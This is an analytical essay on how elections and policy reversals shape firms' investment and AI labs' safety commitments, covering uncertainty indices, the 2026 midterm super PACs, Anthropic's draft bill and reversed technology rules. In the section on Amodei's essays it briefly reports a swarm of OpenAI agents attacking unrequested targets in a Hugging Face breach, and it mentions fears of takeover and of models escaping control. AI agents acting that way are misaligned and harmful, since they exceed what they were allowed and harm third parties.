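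Even a statute can leave firms uncertain about policy if they expect the other party to repeal it. Gavriilidis and colleagues say that the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, a large package of clean-energy subsidies, added to uncertainty because it strengthened the expectation that US climate policy would depend on who won elections. That expectation proved correct in 2025, when Congress repealed many of the act's energy tax provisions.

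### An index of uncertainty about AI

*The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty* (Reyes, 2026) applies the same kind of article count to AI. Its AI Uncertainty Index covers 20 news outlets in the United States, Britain and the euro area. To count, an article must contain a term for AI (which can be a company name such as OpenAI or Nvidia), a term for the economy, and a term for uncertainty or risk. It doesn't need a policy term, so an article about layoffs at a software company can count even if it never mentions a government.

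Reyes links the largest increases to the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023, Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, and the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Only the order is a political event, but Trump revoked it in January 2025 as well. Reyes attributes that month's increase to DeepSeek, based on the articles that produced the increase, but a monthly figure cannot separate the effects of the two events.

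The AI Uncertainty Index has a correlation of only 0.2 with the EPU index, and it barely moved when the pandemic sent the EPU index soaring. It clearly measures something different, but that may not be uncertainty. Reyes also counted articles that mention AI and the economy, whether or not they mention uncertainty, and this simpler count explains 99% of the variation in the AI Uncertainty Index. For most purposes, then, the index measures how much newspapers are writing about AI and the economy.

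To isolate uncertainty, Reyes used the remaining 1%, which captures months when AI coverage put unusual weight on risk and doubt. A one-standard-deviation increase in this measure of AI uncertainty lowers US share prices by 1.1% at first and hours worked by nearly 0.2%. Wages fall by about 0.1%, then fall further. Employment shows no clear change. Earlier in the paper, Reyes used only the months when the index was in its top 5% and found that share prices rose by about 0.6%. Reyes attributes this rise to hopes of higher productivity, which big AI news brings along with the worry.

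In August, Reyes (2026) published new estimates in *Uncertainty* that kept the leftover variation only in months with an independently dated AI event. The initial effects on wages and hours were about the same, but the fall in share prices shrank from 1.1% to 0.3%. The labor-market findings therefore look more robust than the stock-market one, but they still rest on less than ten years of data. Reyes also reports 68% confidence bands, which exclude zero much more easily than the usual 90% or 95% bands.

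None of this measures uncertainty about AI policy in particular. The Economic Statistics Centre of Excellence, a London research center, publishes the index. Its *Why uncertainty about artificial intelligence matters for the economy* describes the uncertainty as being about how fast the technology will advance and which jobs it will affect, in contrast to uncertainty about government policy.

### Is there an index for AI regulation?

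No published index yet seems to measure uncertainty about AI regulation alone. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) comes closest, sorting 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles about the risks of AI by topic and turning one group, on governance and policy, into a daily series. The series peaks around events such as the passage of the European Union's AI Act, and the paper interprets increases as signs that policy is becoming clearer. Reyes, however, interprets the increase after Biden's executive order as a sign of doubt about how the government would enforce it. Both readings are reasonable, because a new rule settles whether the government will act but raises new questions about how the rule will be enforced and whether it will last. The volume of coverage alone therefore cannot show whether uncertainty rose or fell.

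Other researchers have addressed parts of the problem for regulation in general. Sinclair and Xie (2021) measured tone and uncertainty separately in 493,418 articles about US regulation. *Quantifying deregulation and its economic effects*, which the economist Matteo Iacoviello co-wrote, uses a language model to separate articles about deregulation from those about new regulation between 1960 and 2025. It also records whether each article concerns a campaign, a proposal or an enacted measure.

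One could build an AI version of the EPU index by adding a fourth set of terms, as Baker and colleagues did for their category indices, but few articles would qualify. Only 0.5% of articles in the ten newspapers contain both the economy and the uncertainty words, even before requiring terms about policy or AI. In the two-paper example, four extra articles moved the index by 40 points, and an index built on a handful of articles a month would jump around in the same way. A larger archive would help. So would using a language model to classify articles by meaning, as in *Beyond Keywords* (2026), where the model is instructed to accept an article only if it connects economic uncertainty to government policy. With similar instructions, a model could also classify whether an article suggests that AI rules will become stricter or looser.

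### Using an index to study safety commitments

A good index of this kind could help test the option-value prediction that labs delay some expensive safeguards before a close election. Researchers could check whether spending on such safeguards slowed in months when the index showed high uncertainty about AI rules. They would also need figures for that spending, which labs rarely publish. Published commitments are a poor substitute, since a lab can make a promise without funding it.

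The EPU index would not be enough on its own, because it does not record which way people expect policy to move. If it doubled in the autumn of 2028, labs that feared a strict new law might promise more, while labs that expected looser rules might drop existing commitments. The index would be the same in both cases, so a researcher who averaged over them might conclude that uncertainty has no effect. Marking the direction of each event, as Gavriilidis and colleagues did, would largely fix this.

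Political turmoil does not always raise the EPU index either. Between November 1995 and January 1996, a budget dispute between Bill Clinton and a Republican Congress partly shut down the federal government, but the index shows no large spike. Baker and colleagues found more than 8,000 newspaper articles about the shutdowns, but fewer than 2% mentioned uncertainty and only 1% mentioned both uncertainty and the economy. The climate index did rise at the end of 1995, because the dispute threatened the Environmental Protection Agency's budget. A broad index could likewise miss a fight over funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests frontier models, even though the fight would matter a great deal to labs that rely on its tests.

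Newspapers may also be a poor guide to what labs are unsure about. Meta's chief executive reportedly circulated the language of the September 2026 accord, so the company was presumably much less uncertain about its terms than any newspaper reader was.

The small number of labs is a harder problem. Baker and colleagues had investment data on 21,636 firms, whose exposure to government varied widely. There are perhaps half a dozen leading American AI labs, and a national index has the same value for all of them in any month. If several labs weakened their commitments in a month when the index was high, a rival's new model might explain it just as well. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need labs that face the same competition but differ in how much they stand to lose from a change in policy.

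## How firms time decisions around elections

Economists use elections as natural experiments, in which an outside event changes conditions for some firms but not for similar ones. Elections suit this purpose because federal law fixes when Americans vote, so neither a company nor a recession can change the date. A newspaper index, by contrast, can rise because the economy is weak.

The comparison needs elections that fall at different times in different places. If France votes this year and Germany does not, what German firms do gives some idea of what French firms would have done without an election. With enough countries and years, researchers can also account for worldwide booms and slumps and for permanent differences between countries.

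The method has weaknesses. Prime ministers in many countries can call early elections, and they have a strong incentive to do so when the economy is doing well. Governments may also spend freely before an election, which could crowd out private investment even without uncertainty about future policy.

### How much investment falls

*Political Uncertainty and Corporate Investment Cycles* (Julio and Yook, 2012) found that firms invest 4.8% less in national election years than in other years, after controlling for growth opportunities and economic conditions. The sample covers publicly traded firms in 48 countries from 1980 to 2005, according to a summary by the Cato Institute (2011).

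In an earlier draft, Julio and Yook also found that firms' cash holdings rose by 5.4% in the year before an election. The firms seem to have held on to money they could have spent, as the option-value argument predicts. The effects were larger in politically sensitive industries and around elections with close results.

In *Political Uncertainty and Investment*, Jens (2017) found a fall of about the same size within one country. US states elect governors in different years, so Jens could compare firms in states about to vote with firms elsewhere that faced the same president, Congress and interest rates. Investment fell by about 5% before an election, and by up to 15% at the firms most exposed to politics. Close races should create the most uncertainty, but a bad economy can both make a race close and reduce investment. To separate the two effects, Jens used term limits, which force governors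 out regardless of the economy and tend to make the next race closer.

Firms later made up most of the lost investment, although the rebound depended on whether the incumbent won. A year's delay may not matter much for a factory, but a lab can release several models in a year, so a safeguard delayed that long may come too late for the models that needed it.

Canes-Wrone and Park (2012), in *Electoral Business Cycles in OECD Countries*, studied quarterly private investment in ten rich countries between 1975 and 2006 and found that it fell before elections when the main parties were far apart on policy and the race was competitive. If the parties want roughly the same policies, or everyone knows who will win, firms learn little by waiting for the result.

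Firms' response to elections also depends on the electoral system. Amore and Corina (2021), in *Political Elections and Corporate Investment*, compared firms in 39 countries and found that they cut investment around elections significantly less under plurality rule, where the candidate with the most votes takes the seat. Proportional systems more often produce coalitions, which parties can take months to negotiate. After its 2010 election, Belgium went 541 days without a full government. The United States uses plurality rule, but when a midterm leaves Congress and the president's party opposed, policy still depends on bargaining after the vote, somewhat as it does during coalition talks.

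Most of this research concerns machinery and buildings, whereas safety work consists largely of research and software. *Political regimes, investment and electoral uncertainty* is a useful check because it also covers intangible assets. It reports that intangible investment falls by 4.47% in parliamentary election years. Investment in fixed assets falls by up to 2.3% in presidential election years and by 4.43% when voters choose a president and a legislature together.

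### Foreign investment and the fear of reversals

Investment falls more before elections when companies invest abroad, where local courts and politicians protect them less. Julio and Yook (2013), in *Policy Uncertainty, Irreversibility, and Cross-Border Flows of Capital*, studied the money US companies sent to their foreign affiliates around 184 national elections in 45 countries between 1994 and mid-2010. This flow was about 12% lower than usual in the quarter just before an election.

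This paper also addresses both weaknesses of the method. The result was similar in countries where the law fixes the election date, so governments' choice of timing does not explain it. To rule out crowding out and other effects of pre-election economic policy, Julio and Yook looked at purchases of foreign shares and bonds, which investors can sell far more easily than a company can recover its money from a foreign plant. If the state of the economy were responsible, these purchases should have fallen too, but they did not change around elections. This is probably the clearest evidence that firms delay because they cannot undo their spending.

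Foreign investment fell more before elections where governments often reverse policy and where the race was close, and less in countries more open to trade. American companies also cut investment before elections at home, then returned to normal levels once they knew the result.

If each new government repeals its predecessor's rules, firms have reason to hold back investment even under a government they like. Julio and Yook cite a calculation by the economist Dani Rodrik that, on reasonable assumptions, a 10% chance of reversal can require an investment subsidy of 7.5 percentage points to offset it. A US president faces the same problem when using an executive order to get labs to build costly safeguards, because the next president may revoke the order.

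Nearly all these studies cover elections that can replace a president, a prime minister or a governor. The 2026 midterms could not replace the president, so any effect on AI labs should be smaller.

### Share offerings and mergers

Firms also time initial public offerings (IPOs) around elections. Çolak, Durnev and Qian (2017), in *Political Uncertainty and IPO Activity*, found that fewer companies from a state go public in years when that state elects a governor. They compared each state with neighboring states that had no election. The drop was larger for companies that operated mostly in their home state, relied on government contracts, or were hard for investors to value. Companies that went public in election years got lower prices for their shares.

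Mergers follow a similar pattern. *Does Policy Uncertainty Affect Mergers and Acquisitions?* (Bonaime, Gulen and Ion, 2018) relies mainly on the EPU index instead of election dates, so its results are more open to the objection that a weak economy caused them. Deal-making fell when the index rose, and fell most for deals that would be hard to undo. But the effect was weaker when competition made it hard for a firm to delay.

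This last result suggests that competition would discourage AI labs from postponing a training run because of an election, but not necessarily from postponing a safeguard.

### Disclosure and compliance

Studies of whether firms follow safety rules less carefully before an election are a much closer comparison to AI labs' safety commitments than studies of factories or mergers, but there are few of them. No published work seems to test whether companies keep voluntary safety promises through a change of government.

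The closest evidence comes from accounting research. *Elections and Discretionary Accruals* (Ramanna and Roychowdhury, 2010) examines the 2004 US congressional elections, when moving jobs overseas was a campaign issue. It found that firms that outsourced heavily made more use of accounting choices that lowered their reported profits around the elections. Accounting rules leave managers some judgment, and these managers apparently used it to avoid looking too prosperous while they were under political scrutiny.

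Nagar, Schoenfeld and Wellman (2019) found that managers voluntarily disclose more when policy uncertainty rises, though they measured uncertainty with the EPU index rather than elections. Together the two papers suggest that companies change what they tell the public more readily than what they do. Theory predicts the same pattern for labs facing a stricter government. But information about profits is very different from information about dangerous models, so the resemblance is weak evidence.

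### What AI companies spent on the midterms

AI companies' executives and investors tried to influence the 2026 midterms by funding super PACs. These political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes two rival networks. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the company's investors. Public First, which favors tighter regulation, followed some months later to counter it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First's side, as *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported in July.

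The post-election tally in *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists the larger sums. Greg and Anna Brockman gave Leading the Future $25 million, as did each of the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit in the other network. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the donation on elections, so a count of campaign spending will miss much of the company's political effort.

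By 6 November, AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from Leading the Future's side and $44.4 million from groups that want more regulation. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations from AI companies and a few wealthy individuals higher, at over $180 million. The center campaigns against big money in politics, but its figure can be reconciled with the spending totals because groups had not spent everything they raised and nonprofits do not report all their spending.

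Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races, the ones that could decide which party controlled Congress. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries, and 42% of that went on one candidate, Alex Bores, a Democrat in New York. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) explains that Bores attracted so much attention for having co-sponsored, as a state legislator, a law requiring AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards.

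Both networks also had separate arms for Democrats and Republicans. Donors who back friendly candidates in both parties gain some protection against turnover, since they will have allies whichever party wins. Sledge's sources give a simpler explanation for the retreat from contested races: the industry had realized how unpopular it was. The two explanations could both be true.

The protection did not work very well. According to Gage, Leading the Future entered three competitive general-election races and lost all of them. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans AI super PACs supported lost. The Democrats Public First supported won and its Republicans mostly lost, as expected in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage rightly warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the money from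 that of the Democratic wave.

Leading the Future had more than $20 million left and says it is now working toward 2028. At least some of these donors evidently expect political control to change more than once.

### Preparing for a Democratic Congress

Some technology companies began preparing for a Democratic win in the 2026 midterms more than a year ahead. In September 2025, a trade group funded by Apple, Google and others started a project to repair its relations with Democrats, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Seeks to Bolster Democratic Ties Ahead of 2026 Election* (2025). The project was also aimed at the 2028 presidential election.

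*The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026), published in Semafor, reported that by early October 2026, days after the White House accord, AI leaders were bracing for a Democratic Congress. The most detailed account was *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), an Axios column published on 1 November, two days before the vote. It reported that OpenAI had been stockpiling policy proposals since August and planned to release them immediately after the election. The proposals included mandatory safeguards for the most powerful systems, which OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called "speed limits". Meta was also strengthening its ties with Democrats, only weeks after its chief executive had reportedly helped write a voluntary pledge for a Republican White House.

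Lehane described the election as an "electoral portal from one era to the next", so OpenAI was clearly planning around it. He also told VandeHei and Allen that the company's urgency about safety was a response to rapidly advancing capabilities. Both statements can be true, because a company may base its proposals on what its models can do and still time their release around an election.

Before the election, OpenAI was either resisting regulation or preparing to ask for it, depending on whose actions one considers. Its president was financing a network whose position, according to Gage, is that regulation protects incumbents and helps China, while its policy staff were drafting proposals for mandatory rules.

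The clearest case of a leader changing position after an election comes from outside the frontier labs. *Palantir CEO Alex Karp shifts as Democrats gain power* (Radauskas, 2026) reports that Karp, whose company builds AI systems for businesses and government agencies, recast his politics within ten days of the Democratic victory. His shift concerned political allegiance, not a safety commitment. General Motors had changed sides over car-emissions rules about three weeks after the 2020 election.

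### Amodei's calls to slow down

Amodei made the most important change of public position in September, calling on AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to improve their models more slowly. Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, in the incident involving Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

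The essay proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the kind of access its own employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with due attention to whether anyone can verify compliance.

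Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The others depend on rivals and governments, and Amodei stressed that slowing down did not mean stopping.

In October, Politico reported that it had obtained a draft bill Anthropic was quietly showing to members of Congress, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators would test the labs, and the labs could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The bill would also preempt some state AI laws.

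Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, an existing proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D). Hashim thought the draft might even make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model, and could prevent stronger regulation later.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that congressional offices had asked to see the company's ideas in the form of a bill, as quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because the ideas about pacing were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz was unconvinced, since a company circulating a bill is presumably asking for what is in it. *Anthropic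 to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would revise the text.

Amodei's second essay appeared on 30 November, after Democrats had won both houses. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) explicitly links the essay to the incoming Congress. The five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the labs, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. They go well beyond the October draft. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

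On 2 December, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had joined Anthropic in calling for strict limits, with all three doing so on the same day.

### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", VandeHei and Allen report. The term describes companies shaping regulation to their advantage, for instance by supporting requirements that smaller rivals cannot afford. In September, Sacks had already called the alarm over AI a political ploy. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that Sacks suggested the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had been "orchestrated".

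The charge has some merit. Anthropic can afford evaluators and auditors more easily than a start-up, and Amodei wrote openly in his September essay that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without giving up commercial advantage. The leaked bill also fits the charge because it would replace some state laws with federal terms that Anthropic drafted.

But a company can benefit from a rule and still be right that the public needs it. Speed limits on the most advanced systems would fall mainly on Anthropic and its closest competitors, so they would be a poor way to keep out start-ups. Sacks, who advises a president opposed to most AI regulation, isn't neutral either. Supporting the charge properly would mean checking, for each proposed rule, whether Anthropic prefers the version that hurts its rivals to the version that reduces more risk. In the October draft, Anthropic seems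 to have preferred the version that hurts its rivals. Nobody can judge the November principles this way until someone turns them into a bill.

### Waiting, heading off a law, or belief

The waiting explanation is the hardest of the three to test, because labs do not publish what they spend on safeguards. Capital spending is easier to track but is a poor substitute, because it mostly buys computing power, which labs want whichever party controls Congress. For this reason, the waiting explanation is not tested by the forecast in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026), which reported the day after the election that analysts expected AI capital spending to remain robust in 2027.

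OpenAI held its proposals until after the vote, probably because it wanted the attention of the people who were about to take power. The option-value argument for waiting hardly applies to proposals, because they are as easy to revise as promises. In September, without waiting for the result, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access, as theory predicts for a measure that is useful whoever wins.

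Labs also had less reason to wait for the midterms than firms had in most elections economists have studied. The midterms settled who would control Congress, but Trump kept his veto, so labs could not learn from the result whether strict rules would follow. The parties' positions may also be too close for the outcome to matter much. Trump opposes most regulation and Democratic leaders want a bill, but the FRONTIER Act has a sponsor from each party.

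The October draft is the best evidence that a company was trying to prevent stricter rules. It was weaker than a bill already in Congress, it would have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic circulated it when a Democratic victory looked likely. If the outgoing Congress had passed it, the next one would have struggled to strengthen it without Trump's agreement.

Yet Anthropic told Politico that it had been promoting the ideas in the draft since June, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* made the case for mandatory testing that month. Two weeks before the election, the company agreed to revise the draft after safety advocates attacked it. Its later move toward stricter rules may therefore have been as much a response to its critics as to the voters.

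After the stricter side won the midterms, three leading labs asked for more regulation. A company that only wanted to prevent a law might have stopped trying at that point. But the labs' request is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because a federal law was still far from certain. The labs could still hope to influence its terms, or to make voluntary measures look sufficient if Trump vetoed it.

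The case that Amodei sincerely believes in regulation rests mainly on timing. He asked for it in Senate testimony in July 2023, under a Democratic president, and has kept asking under a Republican one. His September essay gives technical reasons, which he says arose in the preceding few months. The politics of that month offered no quick reward, because agreement on federal AI regulation was "almost unimaginable this year", as Basu (2026) wrote in *Washington's AI paralysis*. Speaking out also invited attacks from the president's allies.

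This is fairly good evidence that Amodei would have taken a similar position without an election, but weaker evidence that he would have chosen the same timing and details. The technical events and the campaign happened in the same few months, and an executive who expected a Democratic Congress might have thought a quarrel with the White House was worth the trouble. It is even harder to tell how much the election influenced OpenAI, which began collecting its proposals in August, less than three months before the midterms and in the same month it disclosed that its own model was behind the Hugging Face breach.

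Companies may also have overestimated how much AI mattered in the election. In a BBC-reported poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, cite the poll but note that larger shares named other issues and that AI's effect on the congressional results is unclear. Labs respond to the threat they perceive, so they could change what they promise even if they misread voters.

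On balance, belief best explains Amodei's September essay, an attempt to head off stricter rules explains at least part of the October draft, and the election explains when OpenAI planned to speak. These explanations are all tentative. Suppose each lab's yearly spending on safeguards normally differs from its trend by about 20%, and the labs vary independently. The average for six labs would differ from its trend by 20/√6, or about 8%, so researchers would need to see a fall of about 16% before they could rule out chance. To detect a fall of 4.8%, like the one Julio and Yook found, they would need about 70 observations, or six labs through a dozen elections. The true number is higher, because one new model can change every lab's plans at once.

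## Earlier technology rules that were reversed

Rules for internet providers, carmakers and virus research have been through several changes of government, while the evidence on AI covers only half a dozen labs and one midterm election. Each time a rule was removed, companies and laboratories had to decide whether to keep following it. Their choices are the closest precedent for an AI lab whose government no longer asks it to take safety precautions.

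### Ways to undo a rule

A president undoes an executive order by signing another one, as the political scientist Sharece Thrower notes on the law blog Notice & Comment. But revoking an order does not always reverse its effects. In 2015 Barack Obama ordered the recall of tracked armored vehicles and grenade launchers that the military had passed on to local police. By the time Trump revoked the order in 2017, the Defense Department had scrapped much of the equipment. Similarly, a lab that has strengthened its defenses against theft because of an executive order is unlikely to remove them if a new president revokes that order.

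To repeal a rule, an agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, responds to the important ones and explains why it has changed its position. Opponents can then sue, and a judge who finds the explanation inadequate can throw out the repeal. The process often takes a year or more, and the old rule normally stays in force in the meantime.

Congress can cancel recent rules faster under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, by passing a resolution of disapproval, which the president must sign. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026) explains that the Senate needs only a simple majority for this, provided it votes within 60 legislative days of receiving the rule. If Congress adjourns before the 60 days are up, the next Congress gets another 60. An incoming majority can therefore strike down rules that the previous administration issued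 in its last few months. In 2024 this period began on 16 August.

After a disapproval, the agency may not issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress passes a law allowing it. The act does not define this phrase and bars courts from reviewing decisions made under the act, according to the Congressional Research Service. An agency that wants to reissue a rule therefore has to guess how different the new one must be. Agencies had still reissued two disapproved rules by 2021, according to another Congressional Research Service report.

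A court can also strike down a rule. If the decision is based on the court's interpretation of a statute, it limits agencies under later presidents too. Repealing a statute usually takes 60 votes in the Senate.

### How often Congress disapproves rules

Through 2025, Congress used the Congressional Review Act to cancel 42 agency rules, one before 2017, 16 in 2017, three in 2021 and 22 in 2025 (Hart-Curran, *The Congressional Review Act in 2025*, 2026). Trump signed 38 of the 42 resolutions (Ballotpedia, 2025). Congress needs the president's agreement to cancel a rule under the Act. In 2023 and 2024, members introduced 208 resolutions against 122 rules, and none became law (George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center). The Democratic Congress that sits from January 2027 will therefore be unable to cancel a Trump rule this way unless Trump consents.

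Not counting rules required by consent decrees, the Biden administration issued more than 100 major rules in the period when its rules were exposed to a hostile majority in Congress, and Congress disapproved two of them, according to The Regulatory Review. Across the more than 109,000 rules that Ballotpedia's *Congressional Review Act* counts since 1996, Congress has disapproved about one in 2,600, but that rate understates the risk of reversal because most of those rules never faced a hostile majority.

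Even this 2% makes the rules look more durable than they were. Richard Revesz, who wrote the article and ran the White House office that reviewed these rules, says the office considered the likelihood of disapproval before letting a rule go forward. The administration also finished its most important rules earlier in 2024, before the exposed period. That protected its greenhouse-gas limits for vehicles from the Congressional Review Act, but in early 2026 Trump's Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) revoked all federal tailpipe limits on greenhouse gases.

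Of the 13 rules that Congress disapproved by the usual route in 2025, five had court-ordered deadlines late in Biden's term because advocacy groups had sued to force the agencies to act. Those rules lasted a few months, and the agencies are now barred from issuing similar ones. An AI safety group that expects a hostile government next year might be better off without a rule now.

### How long orders, laws and state policies last

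Researchers who study how long policies last often use survival analysis, a method from medicine for estimating how long patients live after a diagnosis. They use it to estimate the hazard rate, which is the chance that a policy still in force will end in the next year or presidential term.

*To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower 2017) studied all the executive orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013, and found that how long an order lasted depended on both its own features and the political climate it later faced. According to counts in *Between Two Fires*, a later manuscript on the same subject, presidents revoked 31% of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013. If they issued orders at an even pace, and every order in force had the same chance of revocation each year, that chance (the hazard rate) would be roughly 1.2%, or 5% per four-year term.

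The true figure is surely much higher just after an election for an order that the other party dislikes. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama rescinded nine of Bush's in 2009, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's on taking office in 2017. On 20 January 2025, Trump rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda in a single document, including the AI order. On the other hand, the 31% also includes routine revocations of uncontested orders, such as the more than 300 obsolete ones that Ronald Reagan revoked at once in 1986.

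Maltzman and Shipan (2008) found in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* that significant laws written by diverse coalitions are less durable than those written by strong, unified ones. Their later project report, on the research-grant database Grantome, adds that Congress amends laws sooner if they were passed under divided government. These findings weaken the argument that a federal AI law passed in 2027 would last because both parties had to agree to it. But an amendment can also strengthen a law, so the findings do not mean that such a law would soon be weaker.

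Congress repeals major laws outright much less often. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) describes a study by Jordan Ragusa and Nate Birkhead of major repeals between 1877 and 2012. They found that repeals are most likely when the majority party is ideologically united and has just returned from a long spell in the minority. For the Republicans who took over Congress in 1995 after decades as the usual minority, a one-standard-deviation rise in unity roughly tripled the estimated probability of repeal. Unity made no difference for a party that had controlled both chambers for the previous ten years. The Democrats held both chambers as recently as 2022, so on this account their new majority is not especially likely to repeal laws, even if Trump could not veto the repeals.

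Congress is most likely to repeal a law within ten years of passing it, according to Ragusa in *Undoing Past Policies*. After that, the people who benefit from the law have organized to defend it. Ragusa expected the Inflation Reduction Act to have a good chance of surviving the Republican Congress elected in 2024, partly because companies in Republican districts received its subsidies. The act's partial repeal in 2025 suggests that beneficiaries provide some protection but can't be relied on. *Persistent Unilateral Action* applies a similar idea to presidents, who may make their own actions last by strengthening a weak group that benefits from them. AI auditors might become such a group.

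Federal programs are less permanent than commonly believed. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) followed domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003 and found that a program was more likely to end once the party makeup of Congress had shifted away from what it was when the program was created.

The best evidence that policies tend to last comes from the states. Zach Freitas-Groff's *How long do policy changes matter?* examines more than 800 state policies that voters have narrowly approved or rejected since 1900. Because the votes were close, the two groups should otherwise be alike. A century later, just under 80% of the approved policies were in force, compared with just under 40% of the rejected ones, which had passed at a later attempt. If none of the approved policies lapsed and returned, an average of a little over 0.2% of those still in force lapsed each year.

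Freitas-Groff thinks that policies last because people stop paying attention to them after the vote. Policies likely to attract more interest later were somewhat less persistent. Net neutrality and California's car standards are famous partly because governments kept reversing them, so an estimate of the chance of reversal based on such cases would be much too high. They are better evidence of how reversals happen and what companies do next. But AI policy does resemble these cases in that both parties are paying attention to it.

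### Funding rules for dangerous virus research

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. Scientists do it to learn which natural strains are most threatening, while critics fear that an accident could start a pandemic.

In October 2014, Obama's White House paused new federal funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS, and asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. In January 2017, days before Trump took office, Obama's science office published guidance on how to review proposals. That December, Trump's health department adopted a review process based on that guidance and lifted the pause. The policy survived the change of party almost intact. An expert board had spent about two years working on it, and neither party had campaigned on the issue.

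Covid-19 made the issue partisan because many Republicans came to believe that the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. In May 2024 Biden's White House issued a broader oversight policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May 2025 Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and told officials to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days, a deadline they missed. Biden's policy was probably easier to stop because it had not yet taken effect, so stopping it disrupted very little.

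Trump became stricter here while cutting regulation almost everywhere else. A president's party is therefore an unreliable guide to whether any one safety rule will be tightened or loosened.

These rules apply mainly to federally funded research, so researchers with other funding can work outside them. In 2022 scientists at Boston University combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with an older strain of the coronavirus. Officials at the National Institutes of Health said they should have heard about the experiment beforehand, and the university replied that it had used its own money. A university safety committee and the city's health authorities had approved the experiment. A frontier lab that earns most of its revenue from private customers could likewise give up federal money if the conditions became too strict.

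### Net neutrality

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all lawful traffic alike, without blocking sites, slowing them down or charging for faster delivery. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates providers, made it a binding rule in February 2015. A Republican majority repealed the rule in December 2017, and a Democratic one restored it in April 2024. All three votes were 3–2 along party lines.

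In January 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the restored rule, holding that the law did not let the FCC regulate broadband as the rule required. Six months earlier the Supreme Court had told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The incoming Republican commission would surely have repealed the rule anyway, but the court's decision also makes it much harder for a future Democratic commission to bring it back.

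The rule was weak because Congress had never settled the question. Each commission was interpreting a statute that did not clearly address modern broadband, so a change of one vote could reverse the policy. An AI rule based on the Defense Production Act or another old statute would have the same weakness.

After the repeal, the largest providers said that they would not block or slow lawful websites, and no wave of blocking followed. Comcast's promise about paid fast lanes was less durable. In 2017 the news site Ars Technica reported that Comcast had removed from its website a statement that it did not create them. The removal came in April, around the day the FCC's chairman announced the plan to repeal the rule. Comcast said it still had no plans for fast lanes. If so, the company dropped the public promise but kept the practice, which left it free to change the practice later.

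The providers were never entirely free of rules, so their behavior is not clear evidence that voluntary restraint worked. California passed its own net neutrality law in 2018. When the state became able to enforce it in 2021, AT&T ended a program that let companies pay to keep their content from counting against customers' data limits. AT&T ended it nationwide, saying that the internet does not recognize state borders. Providers also had reason to expect that Democrats would one day restore the federal rule, which made open misbehavior unwise.

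### Broadband privacy

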